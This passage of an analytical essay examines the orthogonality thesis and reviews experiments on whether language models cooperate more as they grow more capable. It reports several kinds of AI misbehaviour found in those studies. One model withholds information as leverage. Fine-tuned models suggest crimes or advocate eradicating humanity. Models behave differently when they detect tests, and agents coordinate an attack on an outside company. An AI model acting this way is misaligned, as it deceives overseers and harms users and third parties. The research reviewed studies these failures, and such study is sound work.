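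Whether this refutes the strong version depends on which of Yudkowsky's statements of it we use. In the Arbital article, he claims "no added difficulty in that cognition" beyond the difficulty of finding policies that score well on U. The example doesn't affect that claim, because the agent that wants U can calculate as easily as the hired one that the deal is worth 10 units, and that partners will probably refuse it. But Yudkowsky restates his claim as one about results. However well you could achieve U if aliens paid you to, he writes, an agent that wants U "can be at least that good" at achieving it. In the example it gets 4 units and you would get 10, so the restatement appears to fail.

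Yudkowsky could reply by pointing to the word "can". His thesis requires only one suitable design, and an agent that wanted U without anyone being able to tell would get all 10 units. But concealment probably takes resources. If it uses 1 unit and reduces the chance of detection to 5%, the agent expects a net 8.5 units. The restatement holds in full only if some agent could hide its goal perfectly without losing any units.

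Yudkowsky might instead object that partners who judge an agent by its motives are an unfair test. He excludes goals that specify motives, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. But U can be an ordinary goal about paperclips here, since only the partners care about motives. And because he refuses to make the thesis true by definition, he can't simply rule such partners out. One version of the article has only an unfinished note on the "more sophisticated concerns in multipolar scenarios" (worlds with several powerful agents).

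A better defence is that sensible partners would rarely behave like this. Suppose a partner gains 3 if the deal goes well and loses 6 if the agent betrays it. The partner should refuse only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is more than one in three. The agent's goal matters to this partner only as evidence of whether the agent will cheat, so it matters most when the agent could cheat and get away with it. If hostility is usually a mistake, as the critics say, an intelligent agent that wants U will usually keep the deal, and a partner who understands the agent well will expect that. So the more an agent would lose through hostility, the less reason its partners have to turn it away because of its goal. The critics' evidence therefore tends to protect the strong version from this objection.

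The comparison also depends on how much the hired agent is paid. Yudkowsky's aliens offer as much as a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip. An agent hired on those terms might betray a supplier as readily as a paperclip maximiser would. Partners who could tell would refuse to deal with it too, so it would also expect 4 units. The hired agent does better only if another motive restrains it, or if its partners know that the payments will soon stop.

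Sometimes partners prefer an agent that wants U for its own sake. Many patients would rather have a doctor who wants them to get well than one who only wants the fee. If a patient is worth 10 to either doctor, and patients spot the mercenary one 60% of the time and go elsewhere, she expects 4 and the devoted one gets 10. So a final goal can be a handicap or an advantage, depending on the goal and on the agent's potential partners. This is a problem for Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's version of the strong thesis, which has to hold in every environment. But the handicap falls on agents whose goals are unpopular, which need not mean harmful, and among machines that regard humans as a nuisance, the agent that loses deals might be the one that cares about us.

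### How large a disadvantage would count

Getting 4 units instead of 10 is a much larger disadvantage than the one Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about in December 2015. Yudkowsky's threshold of 95% efficiency, however, applies to agents with equal resources. An agent that partners turn away ends up with less steel and less money, but it may think just as efficiently with what it has, so it could lose every deal and still meet the threshold. Yudkowsky's test therefore fits his sentence about cognition much better than his restatement.

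Christiano (2015), who had assumed a stricter standard, saw only one robust argument for orthogonality, which was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. He pointed out that this tells us nothing about efficiency. In a reply on Arbital, he suggested several ways in which some goals might be more expensive to pursue than others:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, and some of them may start to promote their own spread instead of the agent's goal, like a department that exists mainly to hire more staff. Keeping them in check takes constant effort. A system that simply wants to reproduce and extend its influence might need less of this effort, because it could let its character change with competitive pressures.
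- Some useful algorithms may naturally optimise what an agent senses, such as a reward signal. Redirecting them towards goals in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources.
- It may be impossible to do medium-sized pieces of work in a way that would suit any goal equally. If each piece has to reflect the goal, a complicated goal will take at least slightly more work than a simple one.

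None of these depends on how others respond, and none favours kindness. Christiano thought that a failure of orthogonality was much more likely to rule out human values than paperclips, and that most plausible failures would be "bad news, perhaps very bad news". Someone who hopes that the strong version is false should therefore consider which goals its failure would favour. If an AI that cares about people has to spend effort suppressing processes that aim only to spread, an AI that itself aims to spread has an advantage over it.

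Christiano didn't think that a 5% disadvantage would be a disaster. He called it "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and guessed that we might lose a few tenths of a percent because of it. He estimated that the handicapped project would still win a race 48% of the time, assuming a single draw of luck. If the winner were the project with the better average over 100 independent periods, the same assumptions would give the handicapped project about a 30% chance, and over 1,000 periods about 5%. Christiano hoped that even slight coordination between countries could avoid such a race. He was more concerned that people would misjudge the size of these gaps, and think that one approach was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001%.

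A system whose goal is to spread could be at a disadvantage if others can see that goal, because potential partners have a reason to avoid it. If it is 5% more efficient than a trusted rival, but half of its income would come from deals and partners refuse 60% of them, it earns 1.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 74% of what the rival earns. If nobody can tell what its goal is, it keeps its 5% advantage.

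### When an agent would change its own goals

The strong version is about how well an agent can pursue a goal, while the stability claim is about whether the agent will keep that goal. Bostrom lists four kinds of exception to the stability claim. Two need not involve other agents. An agent might have a final goal of becoming, say, compassionate, or it might discard part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. The other two arise because other agents care about the agent's goals.

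Bostrom calls one of these social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners don't trust it, so it might adopt keeping its agreements as a final goal and let others verify the change. Suppose partners refuse the 10-unit deal because they fear betrayal, but would accept if the agent made this change, and that by keeping its word it would lose 3 of the 10 units. The agent would then get 7 units by changing its goals, compared with an expected 4 if it stayed as it was. The change is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is above 30%.

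The same reasoning leads Gandhi to refuse the murder pill, because he judges it by the goals he has now. But if a tyrant agreed to spare a thousand prisoners on condition that Gandhi took a pill that made him want, for its own sake, to keep one harmless promise, then by those same goals he should take it.

The agent with the 10-unit deal has a reason to change as little as its partners will allow, because it still wants U and wouldn't replace U with concern for its partners if that meant getting only 2 units. The new goal may also cover very few agents. MacIntosh prefers to read Gauthier as saying that a constrained maximiser acquires a preference for cooperating with agents who have a similar preference, and otherwise pursues its original ends. A paperclip maximiser with this preference could be honest with other machines that share it and still rob everyone else.

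Bostrom's other exception is social preferences, where others prefer an agent to have certain goals. Suppose people offer a paperclip maximiser a sealed factory that will make 20 million paperclips if it becomes permanently benevolent. If it expects to make only 15 million by itself, it should accept. It would need to be very sure that the factory would keep running, because after the change it wouldn't care enough about paperclips to check.

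Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to *frustrate* other people's preferences. Thieves, for example, prefer forgiving victims. An agent that wants only U won't pursue a thief if the pursuit costs more than the stolen goods are worth, and thieves who know this will rob it. If it wanted revenge for its own sake, and they could see that it did, they might leave it alone. Gauthier defended nuclear retaliation similarly, arguing that it can be rational to carry out a threat that it was rational to adopt. So when goals are transparent, an agent can benefit from having vindictive final goals as well as honest ones.

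### Binding actions and keeping the goal

One reply is that an agent can restrict what it does without changing what it wants. It could leave valuable steel with a neutral party, who would keep it if the agent cheated. If this arrangement uses up half a unit, the agent gets 6.5 units from the deal. That is less than the 7 it would get by adopting a new final goal, but the new goal would remain, and next year it might lead the agent to keep some other promise at a net loss. If the agent expects such losses to total more than half a unit, it should choose the deposit and keep its current goals.

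This seems right when somebody is strong enough to hold the agent to its word, but less convincing when nobody is, for a reason MacIntosh brings out in his criticism of Gauthier. He thinks Gauthier's writings support two accounts of the disposition to keep agreements. On one account, the disposition is a permanent mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it prefers at the time. On the other, it is a new preference strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

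An agent bound by a mechanism has every reason to get rid of it once its partner has done its part. Potential partners will foresee this, so they will trust only a mechanism that the agent can't remove. An agent that really prefers to cooperate doesn't want to escape, and it now has a reason to protect its new preference. This difference probably matters more as agents become more intelligent, because a more capable agent that wants to get around a restriction is more likely to succeed. But partners may find it much harder to verify a final goal than to check that the steel is in the warehouse.

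A sufficiently thorough mechanism might even count as a new goal. Armstrong's loose test for having a goal looks only at outcomes, so an agent that keeps its agreements in every situation passes, whether or not it wants to be free of the restriction.

Bostrom does write in a footnote that acting as if one had a final goal may do as well as adopting it, but he is discussing a different case, in which agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. If such an agent believes there are others like it elsewhere in the universe, it might be altruistic towards them because this would be evidence that they were doing the same. Suppose two near-copies play the prisoner's dilemma above and make the same choice with probability r. Such an agent expects 3r from cooperating and 5 − 4r from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above about 71%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's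 *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither player's choice affects the other's.

Acting altruistically on each occasion is enough if only the agent's choices matter, but not if its partner can detect goals and wants to know what the agent will do once it no longer benefits from cooperating.

These social exceptions apply only to agents that need something from others. An agent with no serious rivals or opposition, which Bostrom calls a singleton, would have little reason to change its goals to win anyone's trust. The stability claim is therefore more secure for a singleton, the kind of machine people fear most, than for many evenly matched agents that can read each other's goals.

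### Goals that undermine themselves

Some critics think Bostrom's qualifications concede too much. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, argues that at least two of the constraints Bostrom calls "weak" are strong. One is the limit on how complex a simple mind's goals can be, which rules out innumerable goals for any given agent. The other concerns minds that want to be stupid, and Cannon generalises it to any purpose that directly or indirectly undermines itself. Such purposes are innumerable, and an agent with one can't persist unchanged.

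In a follow-up, *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Cannon observes that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* no longer calls the constraints weak. Cannon thinks that, strictly speaking, the constraints defeat Bostrom's basic point. But he accepts a modified version, that final goals can vary much more among possible intelligences than our experience of humans and animals suggests. He also agrees that our failure to imagine this could be very dangerous.

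Cannon is right that the constraints exclude a great many goals, but innumerable goals can still remain, just as removing all the even numbers leaves infinitely many odd ones. The limit on complexity mostly affects unintelligent agents such as thermostats, which aren't the agents people worry about. Making paperclips is a simple goal, and it doesn't require the agent to become stupid or destroy itself.

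The constraint on self-undermining goals is closer to the critics' argument about hostility. An agent that wants to rob everyone it meets may provoke its neighbours into destroying it, so its goal could be self-undermining among strong neighbours but last indefinitely among weak ones. Even if its neighbours destroy it, the agent had the goal until then. Its destruction is evidence about which agents last, but the possibility claim requires only that such an agent could exist.

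Losing resources because of a goal doesn't make the goal impossible either. The agent that got 4 units instead of 10 was just as intelligent as the hired one, and it wanted U throughout. Such losses could still limit an agent's intelligence. A reader who commented on the Arbital article objected that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will try to preserve their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. If an agent has to buy its computing power from partners who dislike its goal, it may never become very intelligent. But another agent with the same goal could start out with the computing power it needs, or live among partners who can't tell what it wants.

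The same reader distinguished how hard a goal is to achieve from how hard it is to hold. Suppose an agent's final goal is to ruin its ten neighbours. They find out and lock their doors, and it ruins only four. Its goal has become harder to achieve, but it can still want to ruin the other six.

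## Whether language models cooperate more as they become more capable

If hostility is usually a mistake, better planners should make that mistake less often. Researchers can test this by having many language models play the same games and checking whether the more capable ones cooperate more.

Whether the results are evidence about a model's goals depends on the game. Suppose a model plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against Tit for Tat, with Axelrod's payoffs, and knows that the tenth round is the last. It gets 30 points if it always cooperates and 14 if it always defects, so a model that wants only points has good reason to cooperate. But it can get 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when its partner has no chance to retaliate. Cooperating in the first nine rounds shows that the model can play the game. Cooperating means giving up points only in the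 tenth round, so that is the only round in which a model that cares about its partner should behave differently from one that doesn't.

### When cooperation pays

The critics' prediction fits some of the results that Payne and Alloui-Cros reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models played each other and, in most of the tournaments, classic programs such as Tit for Tat. Strategies could gain or lose copies in the next phase depending on their scores. When each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% of the time and the more advanced Gemini 2.5 Flash 85%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated 81% of the time and the more advanced GPT-4o mini 88%. The more advanced models also cooperated more when the chance of ending was 25%.

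Cooperation should be worthwhile in both conditions, because the weight on the next round is above the 0.5 that these payoffs require. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran a tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, which puts the weight below 0.5.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Weight on the next round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
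| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini played as a player that wants only points should. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. Every model was instructed to maximise its total score, so GPT-4o mini's cooperation may have been poor play rather than kindness. Gemini's play is also weak evidence about its own goals, because it was given the goal of scoring points.

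Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. They argue that recalling published research wouldn't have helped the models much, partly because it didn't cover games between language models. But a model needs to recall only that cooperation is worthwhile when a relationship is likely to last, which almost any introduction to the subject explains.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, including 63 from the prisoner's dilemma family. GPT-4, the most capable of the three, never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. When told in advance how this partner would behave, GPT-4 exploited it more thoroughly, defecting in all ten rounds, which gave GPT-4 the most points.

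GPT-4 became more forgiving when it was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it began cooperating again in the third round. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the units of payment did not have this effect. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a similar contrast in work by Fontana and colleagues, in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, while the newer Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

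*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games, in almost 52,000 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the models the rules, the number of rounds and the history of play. Only some opponents punished defection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

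Claude Opus 4.6 played much like Tit for Tat. It cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated, but less than 5% of the time after its partner defected. This strategy scores well against partners that also retaliate, so it fits the prediction about capable agents without showing that Claude cares about anyone. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner cooperated. Against Tit for Tat, a player like that gets about half the points it could have, so GPT-5 Nano may be selfish, but it doesn't pursue its own score intelligently.

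### More reasoning and less giving

Cooperating lowers a player's own score more clearly in games played only once. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and decide whether to put them into a common pool. The pool doubles and the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, whatever the others do. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give its partner 100 points, which double on the way. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

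| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude with extended thinking still gave far more often than DeepSeek-V3 did without it.

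Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning in the public goods game. With 15 reasoning steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. In one trial they describe, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The prompt hadn't asked GPT-4o to look after itself, so the steps added a goal as well as helping it work out how to achieve one.

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback rewards models for seeming generous, while some reasoning techniques come from research on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They present this as a possible explanation that needs more work. The explanation would have to account for DeepSeek-V3, which hardly cooperated even without extra reasoning.

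Models may also have given some points in the hope of being repaid later, since the prompt described future interaction as uncertain. The approach o1 took made sense for one round but turned out badly over ten. In a ten-round version of the public goods game, where players could punish free-riders only by ceasing to contribute, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall.

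A stronger deterrent might make capable models contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The copies could choose a group whose members could reward or punish one another, or a group whose members could not. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

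If all seven players are in the same group, one who contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens compared with contributing all 20. One punishment token from each of the others would take away 18, more than the gain from free-riding. But Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people in a similar experiment, with very little punishment. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 and chose the group without punishment 72% of the time. As a result, the o1-mini groups earned about 40 tokens per player in each round, compared with 48 for GPT-4o.

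Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, and their prompts didn't suggest a goal. They changed the rules and rewrote the prompt as a story for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, and the difference between the two models largely remained. Their general conclusion, that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, fits their o3-mini results less well. That model contributed 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. The last figure comes from a single run in which nearly a third of contributions were five tokens or fewer, so the trend may not be reliable. Still, with more reasoning, o3-mini seems to have given more and GPT-4o less.

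### Cooperation in the last round

The final round of Affonso's ten-round games provides the most direct evidence about cooperation that doesn't benefit the cooperator. People cooperate in that round about 10–20% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

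Judged only by the first nine rounds, Gemini 3 Pro might have seemed a fairly considerate partner. Affonso thinks Claude's record is consistent with cooperation as a final goal, but he can't rule out that Claude doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game.

Claude's habit of copying its partners makes this second explanation quite plausible. If about 59% of its partners cooperated in the ninth round, and Claude responded at its usual rates without adjusting for the final round, it would cooperate about 57% of the time in the tenth. An agent that cared about its partners might do the same, but so might one that had learned a good rule for repeated games and failed to notice that the final round is an exception. The sample was also small, because the largest models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

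A more basic problem with using points to infer a model's goals is that the model may not be trying to get points. A paperclip maximiser in a laboratory game has no use for them. If it predicts that people will trust and copy models that cooperate, it might cooperate even in the last round, because the influence it gained would serve its goal and the points it lost would not.

Conversely, a model that defects in a game may still care about people. Someone who cares deeply about others might play ruthlessly at cards, because that is how the game works and nobody gets hurt. A model might likewise defect in the last round because the game is a textbook problem with a textbook answer, or because its opponent is only a simple program. Gemini 3 Pro's defection therefore isn't strong evidence that it would sacrifice people's interests if the stakes were real.

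Cooperation in the last round is still better evidence about a model's goals than cooperation under threat. How much better depends on how often indifferent models would also cooperate, out of habit or a wish to impress. We would learn much more from experiments that could rule out those explanations than from extra rounds of the same game.

### When helping is free

An experiment in which helping has no direct cost avoids some of these difficulties, because withholding help doesn't protect a model's score in any obvious way. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents usually held the missing pieces and could send them without paying anything or losing the information themselves. The prompt told the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

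Software that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50%, and o3, which is generally more capable than o3-mini, only 17%. Across the eight models, with five runs each, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16, which is close to zero, but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

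A low score could mean that a model was unwilling to help or that it was bad at the work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum score, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, the score was 15% of the maximum. In its private notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and 39% of the notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

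Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task, almost tripled o3's output, though it still completed only about half of the maximum. An agent whose goal was the group's success would not have needed the bonus. This suggests that o3 had not fully adopted the goal in its instructions, although this result doesn't show what goal it had instead.

o3 may also have misjudged what the instructions required. Its output rose by 83% when the instructions explicitly told agents to send information to anyone who asked for it. Since every agent needed information from the others, o3 may have thought that holding some back would help it negotiate, even though the rules did not reward this. The game had no formal punishment, but agents could withhold information from anyone who had refused them.

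The results for o3-mini raise doubts about the method. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but when software made the requests, its group completed only 17% of the maximum. If o3-mini were simply unwilling to share, it should have done badly in both versions. Perhaps the many automatic requests confused it, in which case the test measured more than its willingness to help.

### The effects of developers and of wording

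In Affonso's results, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 6% for GPT-5 mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models are generally more capable, so if capability mattered most, cooperation should have changed in the same direction in both companies' models.

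Larger models may still cooperate more than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models. The larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the small ones. Some of the difference between the Claude models may come from their opponents, because the small models played other language models as well as fixed programs, while the large ones played only fixed programs.

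This evidence counts against any simple law that intelligence makes agents cooperate. It also gives some reason to doubt that intelligence makes no difference, since cooperation varies with capability within some model families. But the pattern depends heavily on the developer, which is another reason for likelihood claims to specify how the models were trained.

Small changes to a game can also have large effects. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same number changes how much models cooperate. This shouldn't affect a rational player, because the comparison between the options stays the same. The study draws on 12,000 pairings, with prompts in five languages, and the effect differs between models and languages.

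The number of earlier rounds a model sees can also affect how often it cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time when it saw no earlier rounds, 99% when it saw one, and 25% when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time, regardless of how many rounds it saw. But in Affonso's games, the same Llama model cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22% after its partner had defected. In the public goods game with optional punishment, it contributed nearly everything it had.

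It is hard to think of a stable final goal that would explain all of these results, even though an agent with such a goal can behave differently in different games. We might conclude from one result alone that Llama 3.3 70B was very generous, and from another that it was selfish and rather confused. The model may be responding mostly to surface features of each prompt. If so, the experiments are a poor guide to its goals, and it may have no settled goals of the kind the orthogonality thesis is about.

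Models could also recognise the game from their training text. Neutral labels such as J and F hide the words "cooperate" and "defect", but the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are famous. A model could therefore repeat the standard advice, which is to cooperate first, retaliate against defection and, if one is being strictly rational, defect at the end. This is less likely with Yadav and colleagues' game because it isn't a standard textbook example.

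### Partners and outsiders

In most of these games, a model can help or harm only the other players, so we can't infer from a high score how it would treat anyone else. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents coordinated with one another in July while attacking an outside company. This shows that agents can cooperate within a group and still be hostile to those outside it.

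One of Li and Shirado's games does involve a third party. One participant takes 30 points from another, who loses 50, and the model can give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials out of 100, o1 in 59, DeepSeek-V3 in 95 and DeepSeek-R1 in all 100. The models gained no points from this, so their choices are some evidence that they will make a sacrifice over the treatment of a stranger. But the victim gets nothing back, and an aversion to rule-breaking could lead a model to punish the taker without any concern for the victim.

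## Whether training on cooperative conduct produces cooperative goals

A developer who wants a model to treat people well can reward it for doing so. This training might make people's welfare a final goal of the model. It might instead teach the model that kindness is a good way to achieve some other goal, in which case the model would be kind only as long as kindness served that goal.

### A means, a goal or a habit

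Suppose a model answers customers' questions for a shop, and raters reward its honest answers. The model might come to value honesty for its own sake, or it might come to want high ratings and learn that honest answers get them. If the raters catch every lie, both kinds of model give the same answers and get the same rewards. Training uses only the answers and their ratings, so it can't favour either kind. The two kinds begin to give different answers when a lie would please the raters and go unnoticed.

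Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 training questions, a flattering lie is rewarded and the honest answer isn't. A model whose goal is high ratings gets 1,000 rewards and an honest model gets 980, so training favours the first. If the raters improve until no lie succeeds, training stops favouring the first model but doesn't start favouring the honest one. The result then depends on which goal was easier to learn, given what the model had already learned from human writing. Penalising hostility may likewise only stop training from selecting against kind goals.

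A model may also comply in training while keeping other preferences that its developers meant to change.

The model might also have learned no goal, only a habit of producing honest-sounding sentences in conversations that look like shop conversations. It is unclear whether language models want anything in the way people do, but we can use "goal" for a disposition that holds across situations, including those where acting on it brings no reward. A goal should also lead to different behavior when the model learns relevant new facts. If a model has the goal of helping customers and learns that a popular heater catches fire, it should stop recommending the heater, even if recommending it had always earned a reward.

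Checking for such a disposition is harder if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50% of the situations it classifies as real and 5% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 9.5% of them, while users may see it misbehave half the time. Tests can also overstate the problem, since a model might do something dreadful in a test only because it classified the situation as fiction.

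### What models learn from cooperative games

The most direct experiments on this question train models to cooperate in one game and then change the game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some copies received selfish rewards and others moral ones, including a utilitarian reward based on both players' payoffs. They then tested the models on four other games. The utilitarian copy cooperated even where cooperation defeated the aim of its training.

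For example, suppose a game gives both players 4 points if both choose the option called "defect" and 1 point if both choose "cooperate". A player that wanted the highest total would defect. By the test of flexibility, a model that still cooperates has a habit of choosing the action that used to produce a high total, rather than the goal of producing one.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the experiment by Tennant and colleagues used so many training steps, and test games so similar to the training game, that it is difficult to show the model generalised at all.

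Wording may explain some of the cooperation too. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated nearly every time, whatever the payoffs, when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the options were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mix of the two.

Other training produces cooperation that responds more to circumstances. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, to cooperate selectively. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with one another and with a player that always cooperates, and defected against one that always defects. In another game, they cooperated with copies that had learned from the players' combined rewards. Someone who watched only those matches couldn't tell that training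 had rewarded the two players for different things.

The most encouraging result comes from *Pedagogical Games*, which gave a model explicit moral rewards in numerical games with no moral language. This reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive settings with no obvious connection to the games. The change looks more like a disposition than a habit, because the model can't have been repeating moves it learned in the games.

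But the improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games of suitable difficulty for the model, not after training on reciprocity between two players. This is a problem for the critics, whose best evidence that cooperation is advantageous comes from reciprocity between pairs, as in Axelrod's tournaments. Perhaps a model that learns to return favours learns nothing about how to treat people who have none to offer. The result also suggests only that researchers can train some kindness into a model by choosing moral rewards, not that kindness would develop because hostility scores badly.

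Training can also push the same model in opposite directions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of GPT-4o on the choices of a purely self-interested player, and another on the choices of a player that gave some weight to morality. A fairly small set of examples shifted the model's choices substantially, although both copies sometimes acted inconsistently with their stated beliefs. The self-interested copy still proposed even splits in the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. This is weak evidence of the copy's goals, because an even split can be the safest offer even for a player that cares only about itself.

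### Bad lessons that spread

Much of the evidence that training on conduct can change a model's wider dispositions comes from training on bad conduct. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers advocated eradicating humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

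In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 requests in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers to them. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

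Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini by reinforcement, in which the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Rewarding incorrect answers again produced misalignment in other areas, so imitation of malicious text doesn't fully explain the effect. Rewarding conduct in one narrow area can therefore change how a model behaves elsewhere, which must be true if training is to make a model kind.

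After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment, so the malice doesn't look like a goal that a model would protect. But trained kindness might be equally easy to remove. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some support to that worry, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more when trained on insecure code. They caution that this may only show that some models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

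### Whether the malice is a goal

Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from human writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, and found a feature they associate with a toxic persona. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The private reasoning of some models trained on bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

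If this is right, training on bad code moved the model towards a villain from its training data, rather than leading it to form a hostile goal that would explain the code. People have also written a great deal about kind characters, so training on kind conduct might move a model towards one of those. But a model could play either character consistently without having a plan to bring anything about. Many of the misaligned answers are also poor strategy, since a model with the goal of eradicating humanity would do better to hide it.

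Others doubt that the model changes character so completely. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted from the original model which questions would bring out malice after fine-tuning. They collected 822 questions that one could plausibly answer in an evil way, and measured how far the model's internal representation of each question was from those of the training examples. The further away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

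Models that Li and colleagues instructed to be evil behaved badly everywhere, as one would expect of an evil agent, while the fine-tuned models behaved less badly on prompts further from their training data. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A final goal shouldn't depend that much on the format of the training examples.

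Li and colleagues may overstate their case if they mean that personas play no part. A feature can have a real effect in the models Wang and colleagues examined and matter less in others. But Li and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that a few thousand bad examples gave any of these models a general goal of doing harm. They also suggest that the benefits of training on kind conduct could weaken as situations become less like those in training. A model that learned to be kind in customer service might still be kind in a hospital but not when controlling a power station.

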